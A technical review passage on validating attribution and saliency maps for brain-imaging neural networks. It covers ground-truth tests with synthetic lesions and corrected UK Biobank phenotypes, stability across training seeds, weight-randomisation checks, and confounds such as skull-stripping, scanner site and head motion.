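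In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) compared attribution methods on EEG foundation models by progressively masking the most important parts of the signal. No method was best for every combination of model and task, so the ranking Thomas and colleagues found may not hold for other kinds of network.

### Training the network on adversarial noise

The network can also be changed instead of the attribution method. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, did this with adversarial training. For each training example, an algorithm searches for the small change $\delta$ that most reduces the network's confidence in the correct answer $y$:

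$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} p(y \mid x+\delta)$$

The network then trains on $x+\delta^*$. On real scans, the limit $\varepsilon$ corresponded to an average change of about a tenth of a standard deviation per voxel.

McClure and colleagues distinguish activity from information. If a region is active in every task, its activity doesn't help tell the tasks apart. Their reference map is therefore the activity in one task minus the average over all tasks. They first tested this on artificial images with three classes, A, B and C, in which each active region had a value of 1. For class A, a region active only in A has a reference value of 0.67, a region shared with B has 0.33, and a region active in all three has 0. A region active only in B has −0.33, because activity there is evidence against A.

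Every model classified these images perfectly, but the quality of their maps varied widely. When the regions stayed in the same place, the maps that matched best came from a simple classifier that compares each image with the average image for each class. Adversarially trained networks generally came next, and they did best when the regions shifted by up to one pixel from person to person.

They then used activity maps from 965 people in the Human Connectome Project, who had performed seven tasks. Test accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%. The adversarially trained convolutional network produced the maps that best matched both the main reference, described above, and a second one based on differences between pairs of tasks. Its accuracy was 98.1%, not significantly different from the 98.4% of the same network with ordinary training. The simple classifier that had done best on the first artificial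 images now had the worst match with the main reference.

When McClure and colleagues asked what would make a language scan look more like a motor scan, the input-times-gradient map showed activity to remove but did not show that activity should increase around the central sulcus, next to the main movement area. Multiplying by the input suppresses the attribution of any inactive voxel, even if activity there would change the network's output.

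A linear model suggests why adversarial training helps. The worst noise of length $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, so training favours small weights. Like a penalty on squared weights, this tends to split weight between duplicate voxels, so the network's map marks both, as the statistical map does. It also discourages large weights on suppressors.

The reference map for the real scans is still a voxel-wise difference, so a better match shows that the attribution map is more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. But if adversarial training makes a network use more of the redundant voxels, a faithful map of that network should also look more like the statistical map. Removal tests with realistic replacement values, run on networks with and without adversarial training, could show whether the training increases the use of redundant voxels.

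## Tests in which the true location is known

An attribution map can disagree with a statistical map because the network uses different features, or because the attribution method marks voxels that the network doesn't rely on. The overlap score is low in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Siegel and colleagues encountered this problem in multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease that damages the insulation around nerve fibres and often enlarges the ventricles. Brain-age networks tend to overestimate the age of people with such diseases. To find out why, they trained a network on FLAIR scans from UK Biobank and made attribution maps for 142 people with MS and for matched healthy controls. They tested at every voxel whether attribution differed between the groups, adjusting for age and sex.

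LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation gave the area around the ventricles more attribution in patients than in controls, as if the network had counted the enlargement as a sign of ageing. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and input times gradient gave the area less attribution in patients than in controls, as if the network had learned to give less weight to changes caused by disease. The methods split the same way on a second network with different starting weights.

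Siegel and colleagues conclude that the two accounts can't both be true. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they rescaled each person's map and the methods define attribution differently, so a voxel's gradient can fall while its contribution rises. But the difference in definition doesn't explain the disagreement, since DeepLift and input times gradient measure contributions and still agreed with SmoothGrad. VBM can't resolve the disagreement, because it would show larger ventricles in MS whether or not the network used them.

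What could settle it is a task in which researchers know beforehand which voxels carry the information.

### Brightened hippocampi and enlarged ventricles

The most direct way to create such a task is to alter the scans. Wang and colleagues, alongside their comparison with the meta-analysis, made two sets of 10,000 synthetic images, one from a single healthy person's scan and one from the scans of 250 healthy people. They brightened the hippocampus by a random amount in half of each set and added strong noise to every image. They then trained small networks and linear SVMs to detect the brightening. The best networks were right about 90% of the time and the best SVMs about 87%. The table gives each map's best Dice overlap with the hippocampus.

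| Map | One person's scan | Scans of 250 people |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| LRP | 0.581 | 0.766 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.593 | 0.763 |
| SVM weights | 0.694 | 0.744 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first on both sets, as it did against the meta-analysis. The SVM weights clearly beat LRP and Guided Grad-CAM on the first set but came last on the second.

These scores also give a rough idea of how much overlap to expect. Even with an exactly known target and the best choice of blur and threshold, Dice reached only 0.80, so the 0.55 that Wang and colleagues found with the meta-analysis looks better compared with 0.80 than with a perfect score of 1. The comparison is limited, though, because brightening is an easier signal to detect than the changes in hippocampal shape that dementia causes.

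Guo and colleagues altered shape instead. In the scans of 3,027 people, they enlarged the lateral ventricles by giving neighbouring white-matter voxels the brightness of fluid. The youngest 5% got no enlargement, the oldest 5% had all the neighbouring voxels changed, and everyone else got an intermediate amount based on age. They then used the resulting brain-age network to make attribution maps for 370 other people.

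The reference was a gradient map restricted to the brain. Integrated Gradients had an 87% higher correlation with the altered area than the reference did, and input times gradient had a 56% higher one. The correlation was 10% lower than the reference's for Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients between the scan and randomly chosen real scans. It was 117% lower for Guided Grad-CAM and 163% lower for both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. A drop of more than 100% means the correlation was negative.

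The plain gradient's result is not as bad as it looks. The reference map is the same gradient with the values outside the brain set to zero, so the entire 163% comes from attribution in the air around the head. Guo and colleagues suggest that a mask might help the two guided methods as well. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline assign no attribution to the air even without a mask, because the air has zero intensity.

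The network could also use information from outside the altered area. Enlarging the ventricles reduced the average error from 4.87 to 4.33 years, which suggests that the network used the new signal but still depended heavily on ordinary signs of ageing. A correct map would therefore have marked other regions too. Integrated Gradients also matched the altered area best for a network trained on unaltered scans. That network may have used the natural enlargement of the ventricles, or the method may highlight their edges regardless of training. Maps from an untrained network would help distinguish these explanations.

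### Artificial lesions

A harder test makes the network judge what an abnormality looks like, not just whether one is there. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, added three to five bright artificial lesions to two-dimensional slices from the scans of about 1,000 healthy young adults. In each slice the lesions were either all round or all irregular, and the network had to tell which. The researchers measured roundness from a lesion's area $A$ and perimeter $p$:

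$$\text{compactness} = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A circle scores 1 and a square about 0.79. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

Oliveira and colleagues applied seven attribution methods to 2,371 slices that all their trained networks had classified correctly. Each map's score was the share of its $n$ strongest pixels that lay inside the lesions, where $n$ was the number of lesion pixels in the slice. Map quality varied widely for every method, with some maps very good and others very poor even when overall accuracy was high. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that any one patient's map is good.

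Part of this variation may come from the networks, which need only one lesion to classify a slice because all the lesions in it have the same kind of shape. If a network used only one of four equally large lesions, a correct map of its decision could score as low as 0.25. Oliveira and colleagues observed that the maps generally left out some lesions.

They also compared networks pretrained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with networks pretrained to distinguish slices of men's brain scans from women's. They then retrained each network on the lesion task, updating anything from one block of layers to the whole network. Nearly all the networks were more than 90% accurate, and those pretrained on photographs were more accurate as a group. But among networks of similar accuracy, those pretrained on brain scans gave better maps with every attribution method.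 The difference was especially large for deconvolution, a method related to guided backpropagation. With networks pretrained on photographs, its maps often showed a regular grid over the brain instead of the lesions.

### Adding suppressors on purpose

The tissue around an artificial lesion can act as a suppressor, because a network can use it to estimate what the scan would look like without the lesion. Oliveira and colleagues expected this effect to some extent but did not vary it. Clark and colleagues varied it using simpler images of 64 × 64 pixels, each with a T-shaped or L-shaped block pattern, or both, on a noisy background. In one version, the noise at every pixel was independent. In another, they blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels resembled each other, which allows a pixel beside the pattern to help cancel the noise inside it.

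They combined these backgrounds with four tasks:

- **Linear:** the T appears in one corner or the L in another, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the same patterns change the background by multiplication.
- **Moving:** the pattern can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- **Interaction:** both patterns are always present, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

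Each dataset had 40,000 images. In most cases, the maps were worse with blurred noise than with independent noise. When the noise was blurred, an edge filter that did not use the network beat nearly all 16 attribution methods on the moving and interaction tasks. No method was best throughout. PatternNet, for example, did worse when the pattern moved than when it stayed in place.

Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors, which fits the theory. But in their strongest example, the moving task, the pattern was also fainter with blurred noise, because they adjusted its strength so that the networks could solve each task. Its weight in the image was 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with blurred noise, and a fainter pattern could itself make a map worse. The interaction task is a cleaner comparison because the weight was 0.1 with both kinds of noise.

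Two networks can also be about equally accurate on the same task and have very different maps. On the task with moving patterns and blurred noise, a fully connected network was 99.5% accurate and a convolutional one 100%, but the convolutional network's maps were much better. Aligned brain scans are more like the tasks with fixed positions, so the failures on moving patterns probably matter less for brain scans.

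### Changing the label instead of the scan

A network trained on scans with inserted patterns learns to detect artificial changes, which may be sharper or simpler than those any disease causes. Siegel and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving about 45,000 UK Biobank scans unaltered and constructing phenotypes with known locations.

The researchers started with ten measurements that software had already made from each scan, such as the volume of the left hippocampus or the thickness of a fold in the insula. A network could estimate a raw measurement from other parts of the brain, because people with large heads tend to have large structures throughout the brain and ageing affects many regions at once. For example, it could estimate hippocampal volume from the ventricles, in which case a map that highlighted the ventricles might be right.

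To remove this shared variation, the researchers collected 99 subcortical measurements for subcortical targets, or 444 cortical ones for cortical targets, and left out any that described the target structure. Principal component analysis turned the rest into a set of uncorrelated patterns $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, ordered by how much variation each captures. The researchers then used linear regression to predict the raw measurement $v$ from the first $K$ patterns and kept what was left over:

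$$c = v - \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k p_k$$

The network had to predict $c$ from the scan. The researchers chose $K$ by eye, using maps of the voxels that correlated with $c$. $K$ ranged from 15 for the volume of the brain stem to 425 for the area of the gyrus rectus, a fold at the base of the frontal lobe. The correction raised the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay in the target area from 11% to 90% for hippocampal volume, but only from 7% to 52% for the thickness of the insular fold.

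The researchers then deleted the target region from every scan and trained new networks. Networks trained on whole scans had explained between 27% and 88% of the variance in the corrected measurements. The new networks explained 0% to 4% for nine of the ten regions and 31% for the tenth, the brain stem.

It is uncertain how precisely this test locates the signal, because the manuscript describing the correction gives the margin deleted around each region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If the margin was 20 mm, the test shows only that the information lies within 20 mm of the target. That is still enough to identify gross errors, and the researchers counted attribution as a false positive only if it was more than 20 mm away.

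### Scores by method

Siegel and colleagues made attribution maps for people whose scans they had not used in training. A map counted as a hit if the target was among its three highest-ranked regions. With about 100 regions, a random ranking would produce a hit about 3% of the time. The false-positive rate is the share of cases in which a distant area had very high attribution compared with the target and its surroundings.

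| Corrected measurement | Hits, Grad-CAM | Hits, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP (β = 1) | False positives, LRP (β = 1, flat first layer) | False positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 28% | 11% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 48% | 26% | 1% |
| Caudate nucleus, volume | 84% | 100% | 53% | 29% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 68% | 41% | 0% |
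| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 98% | 86% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 83% | 63% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 32% | 26% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 22% | 8% | 2% |
| Average | 38% | 99% | 54% | 36% | 4% |

Grad-CAM did much better than chance on average, but its accuracy varied too much between regions for anyone to rely on it. It found the caudate nucleus in 84% of cases and the putamen, right beside it, in none. It found the hippocampus in only 6%, which is particularly worrying for research on dementia. Using an earlier layer with a finer grid raised the hit rate for the hippocampus to 65%, but lowered the rate for the orbital gyrus from 68% to 4% and the average to 23%, so low resolution isn't the whole explanation.

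LRP maps often spread far beyond the target on both sides of the brain. They did comparatively well for the lateral ventricles, and Siegel and colleagues suspect that LRP tends to highlight areas of strong contrast, such as the borders of the ventricles and brain stem. If so, this might account for some ventricle signals in brain-age maps and some brain stem signals in Alzheimer's studies.

SmoothGrad was notably weak only in the postcentral gyrus. The correction had also worked less well there, leaving 40% of the significantly correlated voxels outside the target area, so the 22% may partly reflect an imperfect target.

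### Artificial diseases, lesions and age

Real diseases usually affect more than one part of the brain, so Siegel and colleagues invented two diseases by combining corrected measurements. People had the first if their gyrus rectus had a large area and their caudate nucleus a small volume, and the second if their postcentral gyrus was thick and their hippocampus small. "Large" and "thick" meant above the 60th percentile, "small" meant at or below the 40th, and the researchers left out anyone in between on either measurement. The networks classified 83% of people correctly for the first disease and 80% for the second. These results are modest, because about 75% of the people were controls and a network could have scored that by calling everyone healthy.

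In the next task, a network predicted the volume of white-matter lesions from FLAIR scans very accurately (R² = 0.93). Software had already outlined the lesions in every scan, so each person has a different true map. This is the most realistic of the tests with a known location. However, it has no deletion check, so the network might also have used something that accompanies lesions, such as enlarged ventricles. SmoothGrad again matched the true locations best, although its maps of individual people were less sharp than its maps for single structures.

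Brain age has no true map, so the researchers compared each person's 17 highest-ranked regions with 17 that a large analysis of several samples had linked to ageing. SmoothGrad's overlap was high. This test provides weaker evidence than the others because the 17 regions include the whole cerebral cortex as a single entry, along with the white matter, ventricles, cerebellum and most deep structures. Most of the other regions in the ranking are individual folds of the cortex, so a map that correctly highlighted several shrinking folds would have a lower overlap.

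### Photographs and the rules of LRP

The ranking reversed when Siegel and colleagues applied the same methods to 7,769 ImageNet photographs and measured how much attribution fell on the named object. LRP and Grad-CAM did well, and SmoothGrad did worse. They think that developers tuned LRP's rules to give clean outlines of objects, and that Grad-CAM relies on the last layer representing whole objects built from simpler parts. A white-matter lesion is a patch of unusual brightness with no such parts.

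This explanation is plausible, but the photograph test differed in other ways too. The objects could fill up to half the picture, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse grid, and the network named objects instead of estimating a quantity. An object's outline is also only a proxy for the regions the network used, since it may recognise a boat partly from the water. The reversal is therefore good evidence that success on photographs doesn't carry over to brain scans, but weaker evidence about why.

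LRP's poor results may be due more to the rule settings than to the method. Input times gradient, which is equivalent to LRP with its most basic rule, did well on the same brain scans. The results in the table are also consistent with this. The two LRP columns differ only in the first layer, where the "flat" rule shares relevance equally among the voxels under a filter, whatever their brightness. That change cut the average false-positive rate from 54% to 36%. Siegel and colleagues accept this objection and call for rules designed for brain scans, though they haven't yet tested which part of the current rules causes the problem.

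So far, the result applies most directly to studies with similar settings, such as Böhle and colleagues' Alzheimer's study, which used the β-rule with values from 0 to 1. Siegel and colleagues tested both ends of that range, and setting β to 0 was no better, with an average false-positive rate of 56%. They also repeated their main analysis with a second network design, DenseNet-121, and found the same pattern across methods.

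### Suppressors created by the correction

The correction can itself give a network a reason to look outside the target. Suppose a raw volume is the sum of a local part $c$ and a part $g$ that the whole brain shares, where the two are independent and equally variable:

$$v = c + g$$

The corrected measurement is $c$. The target region shows only $v$, and the rest of the brain shows only $g$.

| What the network receives | Best prediction of $c$ | Variance explained |
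|---|---|---|
| Target region only | $v/2$ | 50% |
| Rest of the brain only | none | 0% |
| Whole brain | $v - g$ | 100% |

The rest of the brain is therefore a suppressor, and using it doubles the variance the network can explain. The deletion test can't detect this, because deleting the target reduces the variance explained to 0% whether or not the network uses the rest of the brain.

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that the correction could create suppressors, which could account for attribution outside the target. They reply that medical users need maps of regions directly related to the phenotype. This preference is reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim in their main text that any attribution outside the target is a failure of the method, because if the network does use $g$, a map that shows this is faithful.

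Suppressors probably aren't the main reason for LRP's poor scores. If LRP had been correctly showing the use of distant regions, input times gradient and DeepLift should have shown it too and scored poorly, but they scored well. Some suppressors may still have been hidden because the researchers kept only the strongest 1% or so of each map. If a network estimated $v$ by averaging 4,000 voxels and $g$ by averaging a million, each distant voxel would have 1/250 of the weight of a target voxel and would disappear from the map, even though the two averages mattered equally.

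Deleting everything except the target and retraining the network would test this directly. If the network predicted $c$ as well as before, the rest of the brain would be unnecessary for the prediction, and attribution there would be much harder to defend.

### What the correction removes

A more basic objection is that the correction removes what makes real phenotypes hard to map. A network can predict age or Alzheimer's disease from many different regions, but it can predict a corrected measurement from only one. SmoothGrad's 99% shows that it can find a region the network has to use, but not how well it would distinguish the regions a network uses from others that carry the same information.

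Siegel and colleagues deliberately removed the ambiguity over whether a map of a raw measurement is wrong or correctly shows that the network relied on something else. They also accept that real datasets contain scanner differences and unbalanced groups, so a good attribution method may correctly highlight a feature unrelated to the disease. Their results therefore mainly help determine whether the attribution method is at fault. If a SmoothGrad map disagrees with VBM, a gross error by the method is now a less likely explanation than it would be for Grad-CAM, and the network's choice of features is the more likely one.

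### Is SmoothGrad sensitive enough to the network?

Other evidence is less favourable to SmoothGrad. *XIME3D* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) compared ten attribution methods on three-dimensional CT scans with five kinds of preprocessing, in more than 300 combinations. It tested how the maps depended on the model's input, internal structure and output. Maps from Integrated Gradients and a variant that uses blurred images reflected the model's behaviour most consistently. SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of a scan, were less sensitive to it. Thomas and colleagues had found similar results for brain activity in their test with random weights.

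The UK Biobank results show that SmoothGrad's maps depend on the network and not only on the scan. This matters because a method that ignored the network could still produce maps that look anatomically sensible. Siegel and colleagues used the same collection of T1-weighted scans for all the corrected measurements and changed only the networks' training targets. For each of eight targets, SmoothGrad ranked the right region in the top three at least 99% of the time. A map determined by the scan alone would have highlighted the same regions whatever the target. SmoothGrad's maps might still contain a weaker component that comes from the scan and not the network, which a strict threshold would hide.

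Karagoz and colleagues assessed whether a map is faithful to the model, while the UK Biobank test measured whether it finds a known location. The methods that work best on CT scans may also differ from those that work best on MRI, as they do for photographs.

The existing tests don't directly compare Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the two leading candidates for structural MRI. Siegel and colleagues did not include Integrated Gradients, and Wang, Guo and Oliveira and their colleagues did not include SmoothGrad. DeepLift, which usually approximates Integrated Gradients, did well on the UK Biobank scans, so the difference between the two candidates may be small. Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad partly because it doesn't need a baseline scan.

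## Retraining, preprocessing and shortcuts

Even an accurate attribution method describes only one trained network. If researchers train the same design again on the same scans, the new network may be just as accurate but use different voxels, because the starting weights and the order of the scans are random. Many researchers also shift, flip or warp the scans at random. A number called the seed controls this randomness, and changing it can change the attribution map. In a voxel-wise analysis, by contrast, least squares has only one solution at each voxel once researchers have chosen the data, covariates and software, so repeating the analysis gives the same t-values.

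### How much maps change between trainings

Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, trained one network design several times to recognise Alzheimer's disease from ADNI grey-matter maps. For each network, they searched for a small, smooth mask of voxels where adding grey matter made the network classify patients as healthy. They totalled each mask within each of 120 atlas regions and compared the totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two masks are spread across the regions in the same proportions and 0 if they share no region.

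| Masks compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same network, same patient, different scans | 0.94 |
| Same network, different patients | 0.80 |
| Networks with different random starts, same training scans | 0.69 |
| Networks with different random starts and different training scans | 0.65 |

These figures suggest that the regions depended more on the training run than on the patient. The comparison is imperfect, because the masks for single patients had much stronger penalties on size and roughness than the masks for groups. In another test, which avoids this problem, they altered patients' scans with one network's mask and gave the altered scans to a second network trained on the same data. The second network still gave Alzheimer's disease an average probability of 0.82, although the alteration had made the first network classify the patients as healthy.

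Yet every mask looked plausible, with at least one hippocampus and a parahippocampal gyrus among the top five regions for each of five networks trained on different splits of the data. Balanced accuracy on the test scans was between 0.86 and 0.90. Some of the instability may come from networks relying on opposite sides of the brain, which could also explain the one-sided maps in the autopsy study.

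Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, trained a network ten times on ADNI scans with identical settings. Balanced accuracy ranged from 83% to 90% on a test group of 60 people. Nearly all of the average guided backpropagation maps marked the edges of the brain, but only some highlighted the hippocampus. The researchers also listed each network's ten highest-scoring regions and measured how much the lists overlapped.

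| Method | Ranked by total attribution | Ranked by average per voxel | Ranked by patients relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 97% | 88% | 78% |
| Guided backpropagation | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Occlusion | 85% | 74% | 68% |
| Input times gradient | 73% | 69% | 46% |

The 97% is less impressive because cerebral white matter and the cerebellum are so large that they would have a high total on almost any map. The ranking most specific to the disease, which compares patients with controls, was the least stable for every method.

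Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, reached a more pessimistic result with ten seeds and another public dataset, OASIS-3. None of their six attribution methods had an intraclass correlation above 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement. But the networks' average accuracy was only 0.75, and 76% of the people in the dataset were healthy, so a model could have done about as well by calling everyone healthy. There is little reason to expect maps from networks that have learned so little to agree. Shi and colleagues also sorted each map's scores by size before comparing them, so their result is little evidence of whether the maps highlighted the same places.

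Munroe and colleagues found that 62 of the 75 studies they reviewed did not test the robustness of their maps. In one study that did, attention maps from networks trained on ADNI and on a separate dataset correlated at 0.59.

### Stability and agreement with VBM

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, June 2026) treats stability as a sign of map quality. It tested seven automatic quality scores on maps from eight attribution methods, several network designs and two prediction tasks, using scans from UK Biobank and ADNI. It compared the scores with VBM, with associations between the phenotype and regional volumes, and with radiologists' assessments.

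Many widely used scores barely correlated with this clinical evidence, and scores often depended on the network's architecture rather than the quality of the map. Only the robustness score, which measures how stable a method's maps are across random starts, did consistently well when checked against VBM, regional volumes and the radiologists.

A simple model shows why stability might track VBM. Suppose the map from training run $i$ is $A_i = S + N_i$, where $S$ is common to all runs and $N_i$ is specific to that run. If the two parts are independent, with variances $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$ across voxels, maps from two runs correlate at

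$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_N^2}$$

If $N_i$ is also unrelated to the VBM map $V$, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(A_i, V) = \sqrt{\rho}\;\,\mathrm{corr}(S, V)$$

Suppose the common part correlates with VBM at 0.6. A method with a stability of 0.81 would produce maps that correlate with VBM at 0.54, while one with a stability of 0.25 would produce maps that correlate at 0.30. Averaging maps from ten runs of the less stable method would raise its correlation to about 0.53. Researchers who want to locate a phenotype therefore have good reason to average over seeds. But the average shows what networks of that design tend to use, and may not describe any single network well.

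Under the same formula, a stable map can still be wrong, because $S$ may be unrelated to the phenotype. An edge filter, for example, returns the same map after every training run, so its stability is 1, and it may also match VBM fairly well. Radiologists might also prefer maps with clear anatomical outlines. Some of the link between stability and clinical evidence could therefore come from methods that trace anatomy regardless of what the network has learned. Maps from untrained networks would show how much of the link comes from such methods.

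A faithful method can also score badly, because if one network relies on the left hippocampus and another on the right, their maps should differ. In their 2023 review, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues make this objection to Eitel and Ritter's design, which can't separate an unstable attribution method from an unstable network. Eitel and Ritter accept that the networks probably differed, but still prefer methods that give similar maps. That preference makes sense for finding where a disease affects the brain, but it could favour a method that hides real differences between networks when the aim is to check what a particular network uses.

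The 2019 study tested the method separately by keeping five networks fixed and making one mask for each from ADNI scans and another from an Australian dataset. Each network's two masks had a similarity of 0.89 to 0.99, so the much larger changes after retraining probably came from the networks.

SmoothGrad's high stability is hard to interpret. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), SmoothGrad maps from networks trained from different random starts had an average correlation of 0.82, the highest of any method. Guided Grad-CAM had the lowest average, at 0.29. SmoothGrad also located known features well in UK Biobank scans, which supports using stability as a guide. But in the CT tests described earlier, its maps depended relatively little on the network, so some of their stability may come from the input.

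### Replacing the weights with random values

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of whether attribution maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained photograph classifier's weights with random values one layer at a time, starting at the output, and made new attribution maps of the same photographs after each step. If a map hardly changes as the weights are randomized, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

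Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not. For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. Absolute-value maps still resembled the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The correlation between signed maps and the originals fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Multiplying by the input preserves the object's outline even when the gradients are meaningless, so researchers who take absolute values before averaging brain maps could mistake the outline of the anatomy for something the network learned.

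Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet some of their maps still looked reasonable.

The results were different for brain activity, where guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did comparatively well on both tests, possibly because smooth activity maps have few sharp outlines for guided backpropagation to reproduce. The networks that Thomas and colleagues trained on shuffled labels memorised 85% to 99% of those labels but were close to chance on validation data. Anatomical scans, which have many sharp outlines, may give results more like those for photographs. A method should therefore pass these tests on the same kind of scan and network as the study that uses it.

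Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation check on photographs but usually failed to find the hippocampus in UK Biobank scans, so passing the check is not enough to show that a method's maps are accurate. The check also can't detect shortcuts, because if a network has learned to recognise the scanner, its maps will still change when its weights are randomised.

### Alignment and skull-stripping

Preparing the scans differently can change which regions a network uses. In *Do pre-processing and augmentation help explainability?*, Cho and Wallraven trained brain-age networks with and without aligning the scans to a template, and with and without augmentation (random flips and distortions during training), using 100 seeds for each of the four combinations. The networks' guided backpropagation maps agreed on the most voxels with both alignment and augmentation, and alignment made more difference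 than augmentation.

With aligned scans, the highest-ranked regions were mostly deep structures and fluid spaces, including the ventricles. Without alignment, they were mostly in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. Both kinds of network could reach an average error of about six years. Some of the difference in regions may be an artefact, however. Cho and Wallraven don't describe aligning the maps from unaligned scans before using the atlas to name regions, and without that step some of the names would be wrong.

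Skull-stripping, which deletes everything outside the brain, can introduce a shortcut. Tinauer and Langkammer (2025) tested this on 990 ADNI scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from matched controls. They prepared the scans in eight ways, varying whether the skull was included and converting some scans to pure black and white at different brightness thresholds. This conversion removes the texture of grey and white matter but leaves shapes and outlines. They then trained a network 30 times on each version.

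Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were similar for all versions, so the networks didn't need the texture. LRP maps suggested that the networks relied on brain volume and on features created by skull-stripping. Tinauer and Langkammer call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

The similar accuracy is strong evidence that shape is sufficient, and it doesn't depend on any attribution method. It shows that a network trained on ordinary scans could ignore texture, but doesn't prove that it does. The evidence for skull-stripping as a shortcut is weaker. Stripping places the brain directly against a black background, and Siegel and colleagues suspect that LRP tends to highlight strong contrasts like this one. The brain's outline also carries real information, because shrinkage changes its shape. Using the outline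 is a shortcut only to the extent that the network relies on how the software cut the scan rather than on the shape of the brain.

Researchers could test whether a network relies on anatomy or on the skull-stripping cut by stripping the same test scans with different software, or by moving the cut outwards by a millimetre or two. The anatomy would be the same, so a large change in the predictions would show that the network depended on the cut.

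Comparison with VBM could also provide a warning. If a network's map showed a bright rim around the whole brain while VBM showed loss mainly in the temporal lobes, the rim would deserve investigation. But skull-stripping software might remove slightly more cortex from patients than from controls. If researchers used the stripped scans for both analyses, VBM could also show grey-matter loss at the brain's edge, and the two maps would agree because of the same error.

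### Scanner and site

Thomas and colleagues describe a well-known case in which networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise the hospital system and department that took the image. The networks could then predict pneumonia from how common it was there. They performed worse on X-rays from new hospitals.

The same could happen with brain scans. Suppose 80% of patients and 20% of controls were scanned at site A, and everyone else at site B. A network that recognised only the scanner would classify 80% of people correctly without learning anything about the disease. Its attribution map would highlight places where images from the two scanners differ.

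A VBM analysis with site as a covariate would compare patients and controls within each site, so these places should not stand out. Disagreement between the two maps could then expose the shortcut. If the researchers left site out of the VBM model, the scanner differences could appear on both maps and make them agree. Adding the covariate could therefore lower the overlap and make the comparison more informative. This works only if each site has both patients and controls. If all the patients came from site A and all the controls from site B, no statistical adjustment could separate the effects of the disease from those of the scanner.

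### Head motion on both maps

Head motion is harder to deal with because its effects can look like anatomical differences. Movement during a scan blurs the border between grey and white matter, and software tends to measure less grey matter in a blurred image. Thomas and colleagues cite a warning that a model could tell patients from controls simply because patients move more.

Suppose an illness has no effect on the brain's structure, but patients move one standard deviation more than controls. Motion affects measured grey matter strongly in region A and weakly in region B. The table gives the expected results for 500 patients and 500 controls, with grey matter in standard deviations.

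| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients minus controls | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| t-value | −9.5 | −1.6 |
| Relative weight in the best linear classifier | 9 | 1 |
| Patients minus controls, adjusted for motion | 0 | 0 |

VBM would find a highly significant apparent loss in region A, and the classifier would rely mostly on the same region. The two maps would agree almost perfectly, even though the illness leaves the brain unchanged. A network that could recover the amount of motion exactly from the whole scan would classify 69% of people correctly, which could be mistaken for a modest success in psychiatry.

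Testing the network on new sites might not reveal the problem, because patients could move more at every site. Adjusting VBM for motion would remove the effect from the statistical map but leave it on the attribution map, so the maps would rightly disagree. Researchers rarely have a direct measure of movement during a structural scan, though they can use ratings of image quality or movement during an fMRI scan in the same session. Adjusting for an imprecise measure would remove only part of the effect. Researchers could also check whether the network still works on patients and controls who moved equally little.

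### A weak signal in autism

These problems are especially serious when the true anatomical differences are small, as in autism. Chen (2025), in *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models*, used scans of 539 autistic people and 573 controls from 17 sites. Chen trained a convolutional network and passed its learned features to an SVM. On sites left out of training, the model classified 76% of people correctly. It is therefore unlikely to have relied only on features specific to individual scanners, but it could still have used a cue, such as motion, that differs between the groups at most sites.

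The strongest signal on the Grad-CAM map formed a rim along the outer edge of the cortex. Chen rightly warns that skull-stripping, alignment or resampling could have contributed to the rim, and treats it as evidence about the model rather than a finding about autism. Chen also argues that the rim is unlikely to be an artefact of particular slices because it appears from three directions, but a skull-stripping error could surround the whole brain and appear from every direction.

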